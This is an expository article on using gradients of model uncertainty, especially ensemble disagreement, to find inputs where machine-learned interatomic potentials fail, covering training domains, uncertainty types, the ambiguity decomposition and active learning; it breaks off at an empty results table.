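# Gradient-based search on model uncertainty to find inputs where a learned predictor is unreliable

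## Learned predictors, training domains and uncertainty

Gradient-based search on model uncertainty is a method for finding inputs on which a learned predictor may be wrong. A learned predictor is a model, fitted to data, that predicts a number, set of numbers or class from an input. Developers usually judge such a model by its average error on a test set, which consists of examples not used in the fitting. A low average error is weak evidence of accuracy on inputs that the test set lacks, and users often care about one particular input. For example, a patient wants to know how reliable a medical test is in her own case, which its average reliability does not show (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

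An interatomic potential, which predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, can have a low average error and still be unreliable in a simulation. A community roadmap by Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026), *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, calls a low test-set error necessary but rarely sufficient. A defect or a reactive site can dominate the physics of a simulation and still contribute almost nothing to an error averaged over the whole system. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved that such a failure can be severe even in a simple model of a crystal. They constructed potentials with a false energy well in a region that the real crystal almost never visits. The well barely raises the average error, which shrinks exponentially as the number of atoms grows.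 Yet a simulation can stay trapped in the well for an exponentially long time, even if it starts from a training configuration. This worst-case construction does not imply that any potential in use fails this way, but it shows that a small average error does not rule the failure out.

People build predictors because the reference, the trusted source of correct answers such as a quantum-mechanical calculation or a human label, is too slow or expensive to check every prediction against. *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that an interatomic potential takes milliseconds where the quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours. At one hour per calculation, checking a simulation of a million steps would take more than a century of computing. Covering the possible inputs in advance also takes many calculations. *Active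 Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) cites a training protocol that needed 1,400 reference points for the four low-energy shapes of glycine, the simplest amino acid. Eight crystal structures of aluminium took 6,300 calculations, each on more than 100 atoms.

### The training domain

A predictor is trained on pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) of inputs and correct answers. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, and training searches for a function h that makes the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), small. This average is used in place of the risk, which is the expected loss over all inputs from the same source as the training data. Both quantities weight an input by how often the source produces it. Where the source produces few or no examples, the data hardly constrain h, and its values there depend on the form of the model and chance details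 of training.

The training domain is the region of input space that the training data cover well enough for predictions to be reliable. Its boundary is partly a matter of choice. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, write that no unique, universal definition exists. One candidate is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. If the training points lie on a circle, however, the hull includes the middle, where there are no data. With many input dimensions, the hull can instead exclude too much. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) reports that interatomic potentials make predictions almost exclusively outside the hull of their training sets. The hull therefore cannot separate their reliable predictions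 from their unreliable ones.

Both works use the density of training points instead. Schultz and colleagues estimate it by placing a small bump on each training point and adding the bumps up, so an input scores high near many training points and low near a single outlier. A developer must still choose the lowest acceptable score, for instance by checking where errors become too large. The training domain therefore has no sharp boundary, and where to draw one depends on how much error the application can tolerate.

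### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Many predictors can estimate their own uncertainty, and the estimate might show that an input lies outside the domain, but only if it reflects epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking how a coin will land and what the Swahili word *kichwa* means, where the possible answers to both are "head" and "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary, while the result of the coin toss stays uncertain until the coin is tossed.

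The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. *JUCAL* (2026), a work on calibrating both kinds, notes that measuring additional features of each input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of input features.

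A search for failures should target epistemic uncertainty. Targeting aleatoric uncertainty would find noisy or ambiguous inputs, where another label would teach the model little. The choice is easier for interatomic potentials than for other predictors, because repeating a quantum-mechanical calculation on the same atoms with the same settings gives practically the same energy. *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2021) therefore treats epistemic uncertainty as much more relevant than aleatoric uncertainty.

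Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that these two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers have attached to them. Different papers define epistemic uncertainty by data density, information or variance, and these definitions need not agree. The paper also objects to two assumptions that researchers tend to make and that matter when searching for failures. One is that a model's uncertainty is linked to its accuracy, although the model's beliefs are not generally guaranteed to match reality. The other is that epistemic uncertainty must rise with distance from the training data. Because neither assumption always holds, an uncertainty measure is at best a proxy for the error, and only comparison with the reference can establish how good a proxy it is.

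### Gradients with respect to the input

The gradient of an uncertainty measure shows how to change an input to raise that measure. For a function f of inputs x₁, …, x_n, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_n, each the rate at which f changes when that input alone changes. A small step along the gradient increases f more than an equally small step in any other direction. The search uses the gradient to change the input while keeping the model's internal weights fixed, whereas ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the weights on fixed data.

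A crude way to estimate a gradient is to change each input slightly in turn and measure how much the output changes. An arrangement of 100 atoms has 300 coordinates, so one gradient takes 301 evaluations of the function, and the result is sensitive to the step size. Automatic differentiation avoids both problems by recording the elementary operations a program uses to compute its output, then applying the chain rule to them from the output back to the inputs.

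*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function f = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores the logarithm (0.693), the product (10) and the sine (−0.959), which combine to 11.652. The backward pass starts with the value 1 at the output and multiplies by the derivative of each operation in reverse order. The input x₁ affects f through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/2, and through the product, at a rate of 5, so its derivative is 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −cos 5, so the derivative is about 1.72. One backward pass gives both derivatives, and it would also give all 300 for a function with 300 inputs.

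The full gradient of a single output takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. It also takes more memory, because the program has to keep its intermediate values. Neural-network software already runs this backward pass to train the weights, and Baydin and colleagues note that the same pass can also give the gradient with respect to the inputs.

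### Adversarial examples, and why regression differs

Input gradients became widely known through attacks on classifiers, which are predictors that output a class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image x with correct label y and computed the gradient of the classifier's loss J with respect to the pixels. They then shifted every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increased the loss:

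η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's weights and η is the change to the image. In their best-known illustration, ε is about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, yet the classifier's answer changes. Their explanation is that many small changes add up. If a model simply multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of average size m and sums the results, the attack shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel moves by more than ε.

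The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states three conditions for an adversarial example. The new input must lie within a set distance of the original, both must belong to the same true class, and the classifier must be right about the original and wrong about the new input. Because the true class is the same, nobody has to label the new input. A slightly altered picture of a panda, for example, is still a picture of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on adversarial examples as a form of active learning in which a simple rule, copying the label from a nearby point, replaces the human labeller.

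In regression, where the output is a continuous number, that rule breaks down. There is no formal definition of an adversarial attack in this setting and no natural margin between right and wrong, according to *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024), which settles for the nearby input that makes the output deviate most. But a large deviation may be entirely correct. Let f be the predictor, g the reference and δ the change to the input. Comparing the new prediction with the old answer gives

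f(x + δ) − g(x) = [f(x + δ) − g(x + δ)] + [g(x + δ) − g(x)].

Only the first bracket is an error, since the second is the change in the correct answer. Stretching a chemical bond changes the true energy, and a good potential should follow that change. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not well defined for regression models.

Isolating the first bracket requires g(x + δ), so every input found needs a new reference calculation. Searching for inputs that maximize the error directly would take too much computation, because it would need the reference at every step. An uncertainty measure depends only on the predictor, so the search can maximize it without the reference and run one reference calculation at the end. This search is also called an adversarial attack in the atomistic literature, although no attacker is involved.

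### Interatomic potentials and their reference

An interatomic potential takes a list of atoms, with the chemical element and three position coordinates of each, and outputs the potential energy E of the whole arrangement. The force on atom i along axis j is the derivative F_ij = −∂E/∂r_ij, where r_ij is the atom's coordinate along that axis. The minus sign means that forces push atoms toward lower energy. Because forces are computed this way, input gradients are part of the everyday use of these models. The resulting forces are conservative, which allows a simulation to keep its total energy constant. Behler and colleagues report that some recent potentials predict forces directly and run two to three times faster, but do not guarantee conservative forces.

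Training minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors in energy and force. The reference values come mostly from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that uses the overall electron density instead of tracking each electron. DFT is an approximation, and its results vary with technical settings. An interatomic potential's "error" normally means its deviation from DFT, so a potential that reproduced DFT perfectly would also reproduce its mistakes.

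These potentials are mainly used for molecular dynamics, a simulation that computes the forces, moves every atom forward one time step, and repeats. Each step covers about a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. A wrong force can move the atoms into an arrangement less like the training data, where the next force may be worse. *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials With Physics-Informed Pretraining* (2026) describes unphysical predictions that compound until the trajectory cannot recover, and adds that it may be impossible to match the training data to every arrangement a simulation might reach.

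### Active learning and the limits of ordinary simulation

Since no one can list the necessary training data beforehand, developers gather them in rounds. In active learning, a model helps to choose new inputs, the reference labels them, and the developers retrain the model. Chepkasov and colleagues divide each round into four steps:

1. Generate candidate configurations, usually by running molecular dynamics with the current potential.
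2. Score the candidates, for example by uncertainty.
3. Send the selected ones to the reference, usually DFT.
4. Retrain or update the potential on the enlarged data set.

The rounds continue until the potential meets a chosen standard, such as uncertainty below a threshold along the trajectories of interest. Some workflows check the uncertainty while the simulation runs and pause it for a DFT calculation whenever the value is too high. Others collect a large pool of configurations first and pick a batch from it.

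The weak point is generating candidates with molecular dynamics. At temperature T, a simulation visits a configuration of energy E with a probability proportional to the Boltzmann weight exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a configuration 0.5 electronvolts above another is only about four billionths as likely. The simulation therefore stays in low-energy basins and rarely crosses the barriers between them. Successive configurations are also nearly identical, because they are only one small step apart. If the original training data came from similar simulations, they already cover those basins, and most of the new configurations add almost no new information.

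Longer simulations help only slowly, and they depend on the potential that is still in doubt. Cezar and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because a potential needs varied training data to be stable, and simulations need a stable potential to find that data. In the early rounds, the simulation may break down and produce arrangements of atoms that no real material would adopt. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues proposed reversing the procedure by searching directly for configurations where the potential is uncertain.

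Uncertainty-seeking search starts from a known input and changes it step by step along the gradient of an uncertainty measure, often the disagreement between several models trained for the same task. The reference then provides the correct answer for the resulting input, and comparing the prediction with that answer shows whether the predictor fails there. Developers can add the input and its correct answer to the training data, retrain the models and search again.

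## What disagreement between models proves about their errors

The most direct way to find an input where a predictor fails would be to climb the error itself. Cubuk and Schoenholz (2020), in *Adversarial Forces of Physical Models*, derived the direction of that climb for interatomic potentials. For one arrangement of atoms, let E_app be the energy from the approximate model and E_acc the energy from the more accurate reference. The squared error is (E_acc − E_app)². A force is minus the derivative of an energy, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the squared error with respect to the atomic positions as

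A = 2 (E_acc − E_app)(F_app − F_acc),

where F_app and F_acc are the forces from the model and the reference. The first bracket is a single number, and the second is a list of three force components for each atom. Cubuk and Schoenholz call A the adversarial direction.

Both brackets contain a reference value, so every step of the climb needs a new reference calculation. In this work, one DFT calculation took about six minutes on 32 processors, so a 100-step climb from one starting point would take about ten hours.

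To measure how much the direction matters, Cubuk and Schoenholz used a reference that needed less computation. They trained a neural network on energies of silica, the main component of window glass, computed with the BKS potential, a traditional formula with 12 fitted parameters. In this test, they treated the BKS energies as the true values. The network's error on 2,000 test arrangements of 96 atoms was 5.1 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, comparable to that of potentials in practical use. The researchers then distorted every arrangement by the same total amount, either in a random direction or along A.

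| Total distortion (Å², as the paper gives it) | Error after a random distortion (meV/atom) | Error after a distortion along A (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.3 | 5.9 | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 42.0 |

A distortion of 0.5, spread evenly over 96 atoms, moves each atom by less than a tenth of an ångström, which is small compared with the several ångströms that typically separate atoms. Distortions of this size raised the error by a third in random directions and more than eightfold along A. The effects differ because the positions of 96 atoms have 288 coordinates, and in a space with that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. Random distortions therefore usually move the atoms very little in the direction in which the error grows fastest.

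### How a simulation can drift towards its own errors

An image classifier meets adversarial examples mainly when somebody constructs them. Cubuk and Schoenholz argue that a physical simulation can move towards them by itself. Near a minimum of the true energy, the true forces are close to zero. If the model's forces there are noticeably larger, F_acc drops out of the formula and leaves

A ≈ C · F_app, with C = 2 (E_acc − E_app).

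A simulation moves atoms along F_app, so near a minimum it moves them either along the adversarial direction or exactly against it, depending on the sign of C. If the model's energy is too low, C is positive, and the model's forces push the atoms to where its predicted energy is even lower. The true energy hardly changes, so the gap between the two widens. If the model's energy is too high, the same movement narrows the gap.

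The silica network behaved this way. After a single 1-femtosecond simulation step, the error had almost always grown, and had often more than doubled, in arrangements where the force pointed along A. The error usually fell where the force pointed against A.

These falls in error did not prevent large errors in a longer run. Cubuk and Schoenholz also relaxed the silica arrangements by repeatedly moving the atoms along the model's forces to find a low-energy structure. After 30 steps, the error was more than five times the test error, probably because relaxation keeps lowering the predicted energy. If an arrangement's predicted energy starts too high, the prediction would first become more accurate, then drop below the true value, and its error would then grow like the others.

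Cubuk and Schoenholz found the same problem in the BKS formula, which is not a neural network. When they compared it with DFT, its forces also lined up with its adversarial direction, though perhaps less strongly. How a model is trained matters more than whether it is a neural network. A silicon network trained on DFT energies alone had forces closely aligned with its adversarial direction in most arrangements. Training a second network on both energies and forces weakened the alignment a great deal, except close to energy minima. Since developers now commonly train on both, the fivefold growth in the silica test probably overstates the drift in a current potential. Cubuk and Schoenholz left open whether the remaining alignment near minima does any harm.

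### A second model in place of the reference

A second model can stand in for the reference in the formula for A. If two potentials predict energies E₁ and E₂ and forces F₁ and F₂, the gradient of their squared difference is

2 (E₁ − E₂)(F₂ − F₁).

This has the same form as the adversarial direction, but none of its terms require the reference. Because the second model may also be wrong, the search increases the difference between two fallible predictions rather than the error of one.

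That difference still guarantees something about the errors. Let the two models predict f₁ and f₂ for the same input, let y be the correct answer, and let d be the distance between the predictions. Going from f₁ to f₂ by way of y cannot be shorter than going directly, so

d = |f₁ − f₂| ≤ |f₁ − y| + |f₂ − y|.

If two models' predictions differ by d, their errors add up to at least d, so at least one model is wrong by at least d/2. For example, if the predictions are 3 and 7, one of them is off by at least 2 whatever the correct answer is. Both are off by exactly 2 if the answer is 5, and for any other answer one of them is off by more.

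The bound holds however the models were built or trained, even at inputs far outside the training domain. In an ensemble of more than two models, d can be the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. For forces, the same argument works with the lengths of the difference vectors. If a developer can tolerate an error of 10 meV per atom, a gap of more than 20 meV per atom means that at least one model exceeds the tolerance, and finding this out requires no reference calculation. The bound does not identify which model that is or show whether the average prediction is accurate.

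### The ambiguity decomposition

The average matters because users of an ensemble usually take the mean of its predictions as the final answer. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the error of the mean, the errors of the members and their disagreement. Let M models predict f₁, …, f_M for one input, and let f̄ be the mean of these predictions. The error of member m splits into its distance from the mean and the error of the mean:

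f_m − y = (f_m − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(f_m − y)² = (f_m − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2 (f_m − f̄)(f̄ − y).

The next step is to average this over all the members. The last term disappears, because the distances f_m − f̄ add up to zero by the definition of a mean. What remains is

(1/M) Σ (f_m − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (f_m − f̄)².

The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members. This variance is calculated by dividing by M, the number of members, whereas many statistics programs divide by M − 1. Krogh and Vedelsby call the variance the ambiguity, and the relation is now known as the ambiguity decomposition. The decomposition also holds for a weighted mean if the weights are positive and add up to one.

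The predictions 3 and 7 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. The table shows their decomposition for three possible correct answers.

| Correct answer | Squared errors of the members | Average of these | Squared error of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 and 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 144 and 64 | 104 | 100 | 4 |

If the truth is 5, the mean is exactly right although both members are wrong. If the truth is 15, the mean is off by 10. The disagreement is 4 either way, because it depends only on the predictions.

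The squared error of the mean cannot be negative, so disagreement proves that the members' average squared error is at least as large as their variance. For two models with equal weights, the variance is d²/4, which again gives the bound of d/2. But the decomposition does not limit the error of the mean, which can be arbitrarily large, or zero, as in the case where the correct answer is 5.

Rearranging the decomposition even makes disagreement look like good news:

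(squared error of the mean) = (average squared error of the members) − (variance).

Among ensembles whose members are equally inaccurate on average, the one that disagrees most has the most accurate mean, because its members' errors cancel. Krogh and Vedelsby wanted to build better ensembles, so they wanted the networks to disagree. Someone searching for failures instead expects the members' errors to grow faster than their disagreement as the input leaves the training domain, so that the error of the mean also grows. This is often plausible, but it depends on the particular models and data and does not follow from the algebra.

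Krogh and Vedelsby used the decomposition to estimate the error of the mean, but only as an average over many inputs. They could compute the average variance from any number of unlabelled inputs, because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. To estimate the members' errors, they held back some labelled examples from the training of each network. Their estimate agreed well with the true error in their test. It does not apply to a single input found by a search, because the held-back examples come from the same source as the training data.

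### Shared errors

The disagreement stays at 4 in every row of the table because it doesn't depend on the error of the mean. If every prediction shifts by the same amount, the mean shifts with them, and each member's distance from the mean stays the same. Disagreement therefore cannot reveal a shared error, which is an error that all members of an ensemble make alike. For example, if two models both predict 5 when the truth is 15, their disagreement is zero, but each is off by 10.

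Models make similar errors when those errors have a common cause. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the training data are many slightly noisy measurements at x = −1 and x = 1, where y is 1. Straight lines fitted to different subsets of these data are all nearly flat, at a height of about 1. At x = 0 the lines all predict about 1, but the correct value is 0. More measurements at the same two places would bring the lines closer together but leave the error unchanged. The cause here is that no straight line can follow the curve. Flexible models can also share an error, for instance if their inputs all lack information that determines the answer, or if the same gap in the training data leads them all to extrapolate in the same way.

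Krogh and Vedelsby noted that the networks in a strongly biased ensemble represent very similar functions, so they agree even on inputs outside the training set. The error of the mean is then practically the same as the error of each member. They concluded that a large ambiguity always implies a large average error, but that the average error can also be large when the ambiguity is small.

Strong disagreement between models proves that at least one of them is wrong. But a search that maximizes disagreement will miss errors the models share, so finding no strong disagreement is only weak evidence that the predictor is safe.

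### Earlier uses of disagreement for choosing data

Researchers used disagreement between models to choose training data long before anyone computed its gradient with respect to atomic positions. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained a committee of models on the same examples, then asked for the label of an input on which the committee split evenly between positive and negative. They explained the benefit with a guessing game in which one player thinks of a number between 0 and 1 and the other guesses it, hearing after each guess whether it is too high or too low. Guessing the middle of the remaining interval halves it, which yields one bit of information. Twenty such guesses narrow the number down to about a millionth of the original range. Twenty random guesses leave about one eleventh of the range on average, because most of them fall where the answer is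 already known.

Choosing an input that splits the committee evenly approximates the halving. Each model is a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the examples so far, so such an input should rule out about half of the remaining settings. Seung and colleagues analysed this for the perceptron, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with zero. The error fell exponentially with the number of queries chosen by the committee, but only in inverse proportion to the number of randomly chosen examples. However, a committee of two did hardly better than random choice until there were more examples than weights.

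The analysis assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the correct answers perfectly. If that is true and the committee is a fair sample of the candidate rules, then when a large committee agrees on an input, the correct rule probably gives the same answer. The assumption fails for the straight lines fitted to y = x², since no line is the correct rule, so their agreement at x = 0 is not evidence that they are correct there.

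Seung and colleagues found their queries by drawing random inputs until the committee disagreed on one. Such inputs become rarer as the models improve, so the search time grows in inverse proportion to the error. They suggested that constructing queries directly might work better. An existing method for the perceptron already did this by building inputs that lie on the boundary between the two classes. It was much faster and gave only slightly worse results for moderate numbers of examples. Following the gradient of disagreement is another way to construct queries directly.

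Krogh and Vedelsby extended query by committee from predicting classes to predicting continuous numbers, measuring disagreement by the variance of the predictions, or ambiguity. They tested it on a square wave of one variable, which jumps between two values. They trained an ensemble of five networks on a single example, then repeatedly labeled and added whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest ambiguity. The ensemble's error was clearly lower than that of one trained on randomly chosen inputs, and varied less from run to run. In a related experiment with the same function, error and ambiguity were strongly but not perfectly correlated across the inputs. A function of one variable is an easy case, because 800 candidates cover its whole input range but would cover almost none of a 288-dimensional space.

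### Information, distance and the wrong model class

MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, scored a possible measurement by the information it should provide according to the current model. Three different choices of what the information should be about led to three different criteria. If the aim is to learn the parameters of the model, and the noise is equal everywhere, the best measurement is the one at the input where the model's prediction is most uncertain. For a straight line fitted to N measurements at x₁, …, x_N with noise variance σ², the variance of the prediction at x is

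σ² [1/N + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²],

where x̄ is the mean of the measured inputs. The variance grows without limit as x moves away from x̄, so the criterion always calls for a measurement as far out as the experimenter allows. The textbook chapter *Model-based Design for GPs* gives the corresponding result for several inputs, that an optimal design for learning regression coefficients places them at the corners of the permitted region.

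Measuring at the edges is sensible if the relation is a straight line, since distant points fix the slope best. All three of MacKay's criteria assume that the set of candidate models is correct, and MacKay wrote that this "may prove to be their main weakness". For y = x², the formula gives the largest variance at the two ends of the interval from −1 to 1, so the criterion would keep choosing those points and would never choose x = 0, where the line is most wrong.

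Cohn (1996), in *Minimizing Statistical Bias with Queries*, chose measurements to reduce an estimate of the squared bias, a part of the error that variance leaves out. It is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different data sets. On two simple problems, this gave better results than choosing measurements to reduce the variance, even when the data were noisy. Variance can therefore be the less useful target, although two simple problems are not enough to show which choice is better in general.

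The preference for distant points is a problem even when the model class is right, because those points may be irrelevant to how the model will be used. According to *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), the most common score for information about a model's parameters ignores which inputs the model will be used on, so it tends to select data of limited relevance. For an interatomic potential, the extreme case is a heap of overlapping atoms. Models may disagree enormously about it, and a reference calculation would confirm that some of them are wrong, but the result would be of no use in simulating a real material. An uncertainty-seeking search therefore needs both a measure of uncertainty to maximize and a limit on how far it may move from realistic inputs.

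## Uncertainty measures that a gradient can follow

A search can follow an uncertainty measure only if the measure has a useful gradient. The vote count of a committee of classifiers doesn't, because a tiny change to the input usually changes no votes, so the gradient is zero. The variance of continuous predictions does, because it changes smoothly with the input. The measure must also rise as the input leaves the training domain. Otherwise the search will stay among inputs that the predictor already handles well.

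The measure should rank inputs by their errors, but it need not give the size of the error. If U is the measure and g is any smooth increasing function, the chain rule gives

∇g(U) = g′(U) ∇U,

so U and g(U) have gradients in the same direction. A measure that is a thousand times too small can still lead the search the right way. Its size starts to matter when a method adds it to another quantity. For example, *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (2023) adds the gradient of an uncertainty to the forces in a simulation, and rescales it first because the two differ in magnitude.

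An uncertainty measure can rank existing inputs well and still be a poor guide for a search. The search looks for inputs where the measure is highest, so it will also find inputs where the measure is high by mistake. A fixed pool of test inputs may contain none of these.

### Ensemble variance of energies and forces

For an ensemble of M interatomic potentials, let E_m be the energy that potential m predicts for an arrangement of n atoms, and let F_i,m be its force on atom i. The ensemble means are μ_E and μ_F,i. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, define the variances of energy and force as

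σ_E² = 1/(M − 1) Σ_m (E_m − μ_E)²,

σ_F² = 1/(M − 1) Σ_m [ 1/(3n) Σ_i |F_i,m − μ_F,i|² ].

They prefer the force variance, because forces typically vary more than energies when a potential overfits or leaves its training domain. Suppose two predicted energies differ by a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.01 electronvolts that repeats every 0.5 ångströms as an atom moves. The forces then differ by up to 0.01 × 2π/0.5, or about 0.13 electronvolts per ångström. A shorter wavelength gives a larger force difference for the same energy difference. Where two energy curves cross, the energies agree but the forces can still differ. Conversely, a constant offset between two potentials raises the energy variance but doesn't affect a simulation, which uses only forces.

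Forces also show where in a structure the models disagree. In the total energy, disagreements about different groups of atoms can cancel. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calls an energy criterion for single atoms physically meaningless, because nobody can properly divide a structure's energy among its atoms. But σ_F² averages over atoms, so in a structure of 699 atoms, a disagreement about one atom contributes only 1/699 of its squared size. Using the largest deviation of any atom avoids this dilution, but then the gradient can jump whenever the atom with the largest deviation changes.

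The energy variance has the simpler gradient. Because ∇E_m = −F_m, where F_m lists all the forces from potential m, the gradient is

∇σ_E² = −2/(M − 1) Σ_m (E_m − μ_E) F_m.

This needs only energies and forces, which the potentials compute anyway. The force variance already contains first derivatives of the energy, so differentiating it gives second derivatives:

∇σ_F² = −2/(3n(M − 1)) Σ_m H_m (F_m − μ_F).

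Here H_m is the matrix of second derivatives of E_m with respect to the atomic positions. The terms containing the derivative of the mean force cancel because the deviations F_m − μ_F sum to zero.

For 100 atoms, H_m has 300 × 300 = 90,000 entries, but the search needs only the product of H_m with the deviation F_m − μ_F. A program can get this product without computing every entry. It holds the deviation constant, multiplies it by the forces, sums the result, and runs another backward pass. For each ensemble member, this takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the forces. The potential must be smooth enough to have meaningful second derivatives. If a potential predicts forces directly instead of differentiating an energy, first derivatives of its output are enough.

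Both gradients are zero where all the members agree exactly, so a search that starts at such a point needs a small random displacement. The main computational burden is training and running M networks. Tan and colleagues found that five networks took about five times the training time and memory of a single one. The main weakness is that the members can make the same error, which their disagreement doesn't reveal.

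### Measures from a single network

Mean-variance estimation trains one network to output a variance along with its prediction. For a true force component F, a prediction μ and a variance σ², the loss is

½ log(2πσ²) + (F − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalizes a large variance, and the second penalizes a small variance where the error is large. For a given error, the sum is smallest when σ² = (F − μ)², so the network learns to predict its own squared error. Since σ² is an output of the network, a single backward pass gives its gradient.

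Training fits σ² only at the training inputs, and nothing makes it large elsewhere. Strictly, σ² describes aleatoric uncertainty. DFT data have almost none, so Tan and colleagues conclude that σ² in their networks must reflect some epistemic uncertainty. The loss can also make the predictions less accurate. Its derivative with respect to μ is (μ − F)/σ², so training corrects errors more weakly where σ² is already large.

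Deep evidential regression also uses one network, but treats the mean and the variance as unknown quantities with distributions of their own:

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν), σ² ~ Γ⁻¹(α, β),

where N is the normal distribution and Γ⁻¹ is the inverse-gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers. The network supplies γ, ν, α and β. From these, the aleatoric uncertainty is β/(α − 1) and the epistemic uncertainty is

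Var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1)).

Dividing by ν works like averaging ν measurements, so ν stands for the amount of evidence behind a prediction. An extra term in the loss penalizes large values of ν and α where the prediction is wrong. Training tends to drive ν, α − 1 and β towards zero, and with such a small denominator, a tiny change in any one of them changes the ratio greatly.

A Gaussian mixture model measures how unfamiliar an input is. A network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, its latent features ξ, before computing the final prediction. After ordinary training, the developer fits a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions to the features of the training data. The uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the density at the new input:

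U(x) = −log Σ_k π_k N(ξ(x); μ_k, Σ_k),

where π_k, μ_k and Σ_k are the weight, centre and spread of distribution k. With a single distribution, U is half the squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the spread in each direction, plus a constant. It therefore keeps growing as the features move away from the training data, which gives the search a direction to follow.

The mixture requires no change to the network and adds little computation, but someone has to choose K for each data set. It also measures unfamiliarity rather than error, so it can miss errors in densely sampled regions. The supplement by Tan and colleagues notes that U can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1. If the search multiplies U by a Boltzmann weight, a negative U reverses the weight's effect, and the search favors improbable configurations.

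### One search on four measures

Tan and colleagues ran Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues' search on the ensemble force variance and the three single-network measures, using the same type of network, PaiNN, throughout. They scored the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the uncertainties and the errors are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that an input with a large error has a higher uncertainty than one with a small error, so 0.5 is chance. Finally, they checked how well the sizes of the uncertainties matched the errors.

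The first data set, rMD17, consists of snapshots from simulations of ten small organic molecules. The test snapshots were a random sample from the same simulations as the training data, so they lay inside the training domain. Averaged over the molecules, the area under the ROC curve was 0.854 for evidential regression, 0.819 for mean-variance estimation, 0.801 for the ensemble of five networks and 0.766 for the mixture. Scores differed more between molecules than these averages did between methods. Evidential regression, for example, scored 0.924 on toluene but 0.764 on benzene. Mean-variance estimation ranked errors well even though its force predictions were the least accurate of the four.

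Evidential regression had the best ranking, but its values spanned eight orders of magnitude and fell into two separate bands. In the published version, Tan and colleagues found that the bands depended heavily on the type of atom and were unrelated to the force errors. They suspected the complicated loss function but could not identify a definite cause. A search on such a measure could move from the lower band to the higher one without reaching a larger error.

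#### Ammonia

The ammonia experiment tested extrapolation to higher energies. The training set had 78 geometries with energies up to about 5 kcal/mol (1 kcal/mol is about 0.043 electronvolts). The test set had 200 geometries with energies up to 100 kcal/mol in the preprint and 129 with energies up to 70 kcal/mol in the published version. Each of two search rounds added 20 new geometries, labelled with DFT, to the training data for the uncertainty measure used to find them.

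Before and after the search, the researchers ran 100 simulations of 5 picoseconds at each of four temperatures. They counted a simulation as stable if the distance between any two atoms stayed between 0.75 and 2.25 ångströms and the predicted energy did not fall below that of the ground state. In the table, the stability figures are from the preprint and the force errors from the published version. *BLIPs* (Coscia, de Haan and Welling, 2025) lists the rank correlations for the smaller test set.

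| Measure | Stable simulations before the search | Rank correlation with force error | Force error before (kcal/mol/Å) | Force error after two rounds (kcal/mol/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
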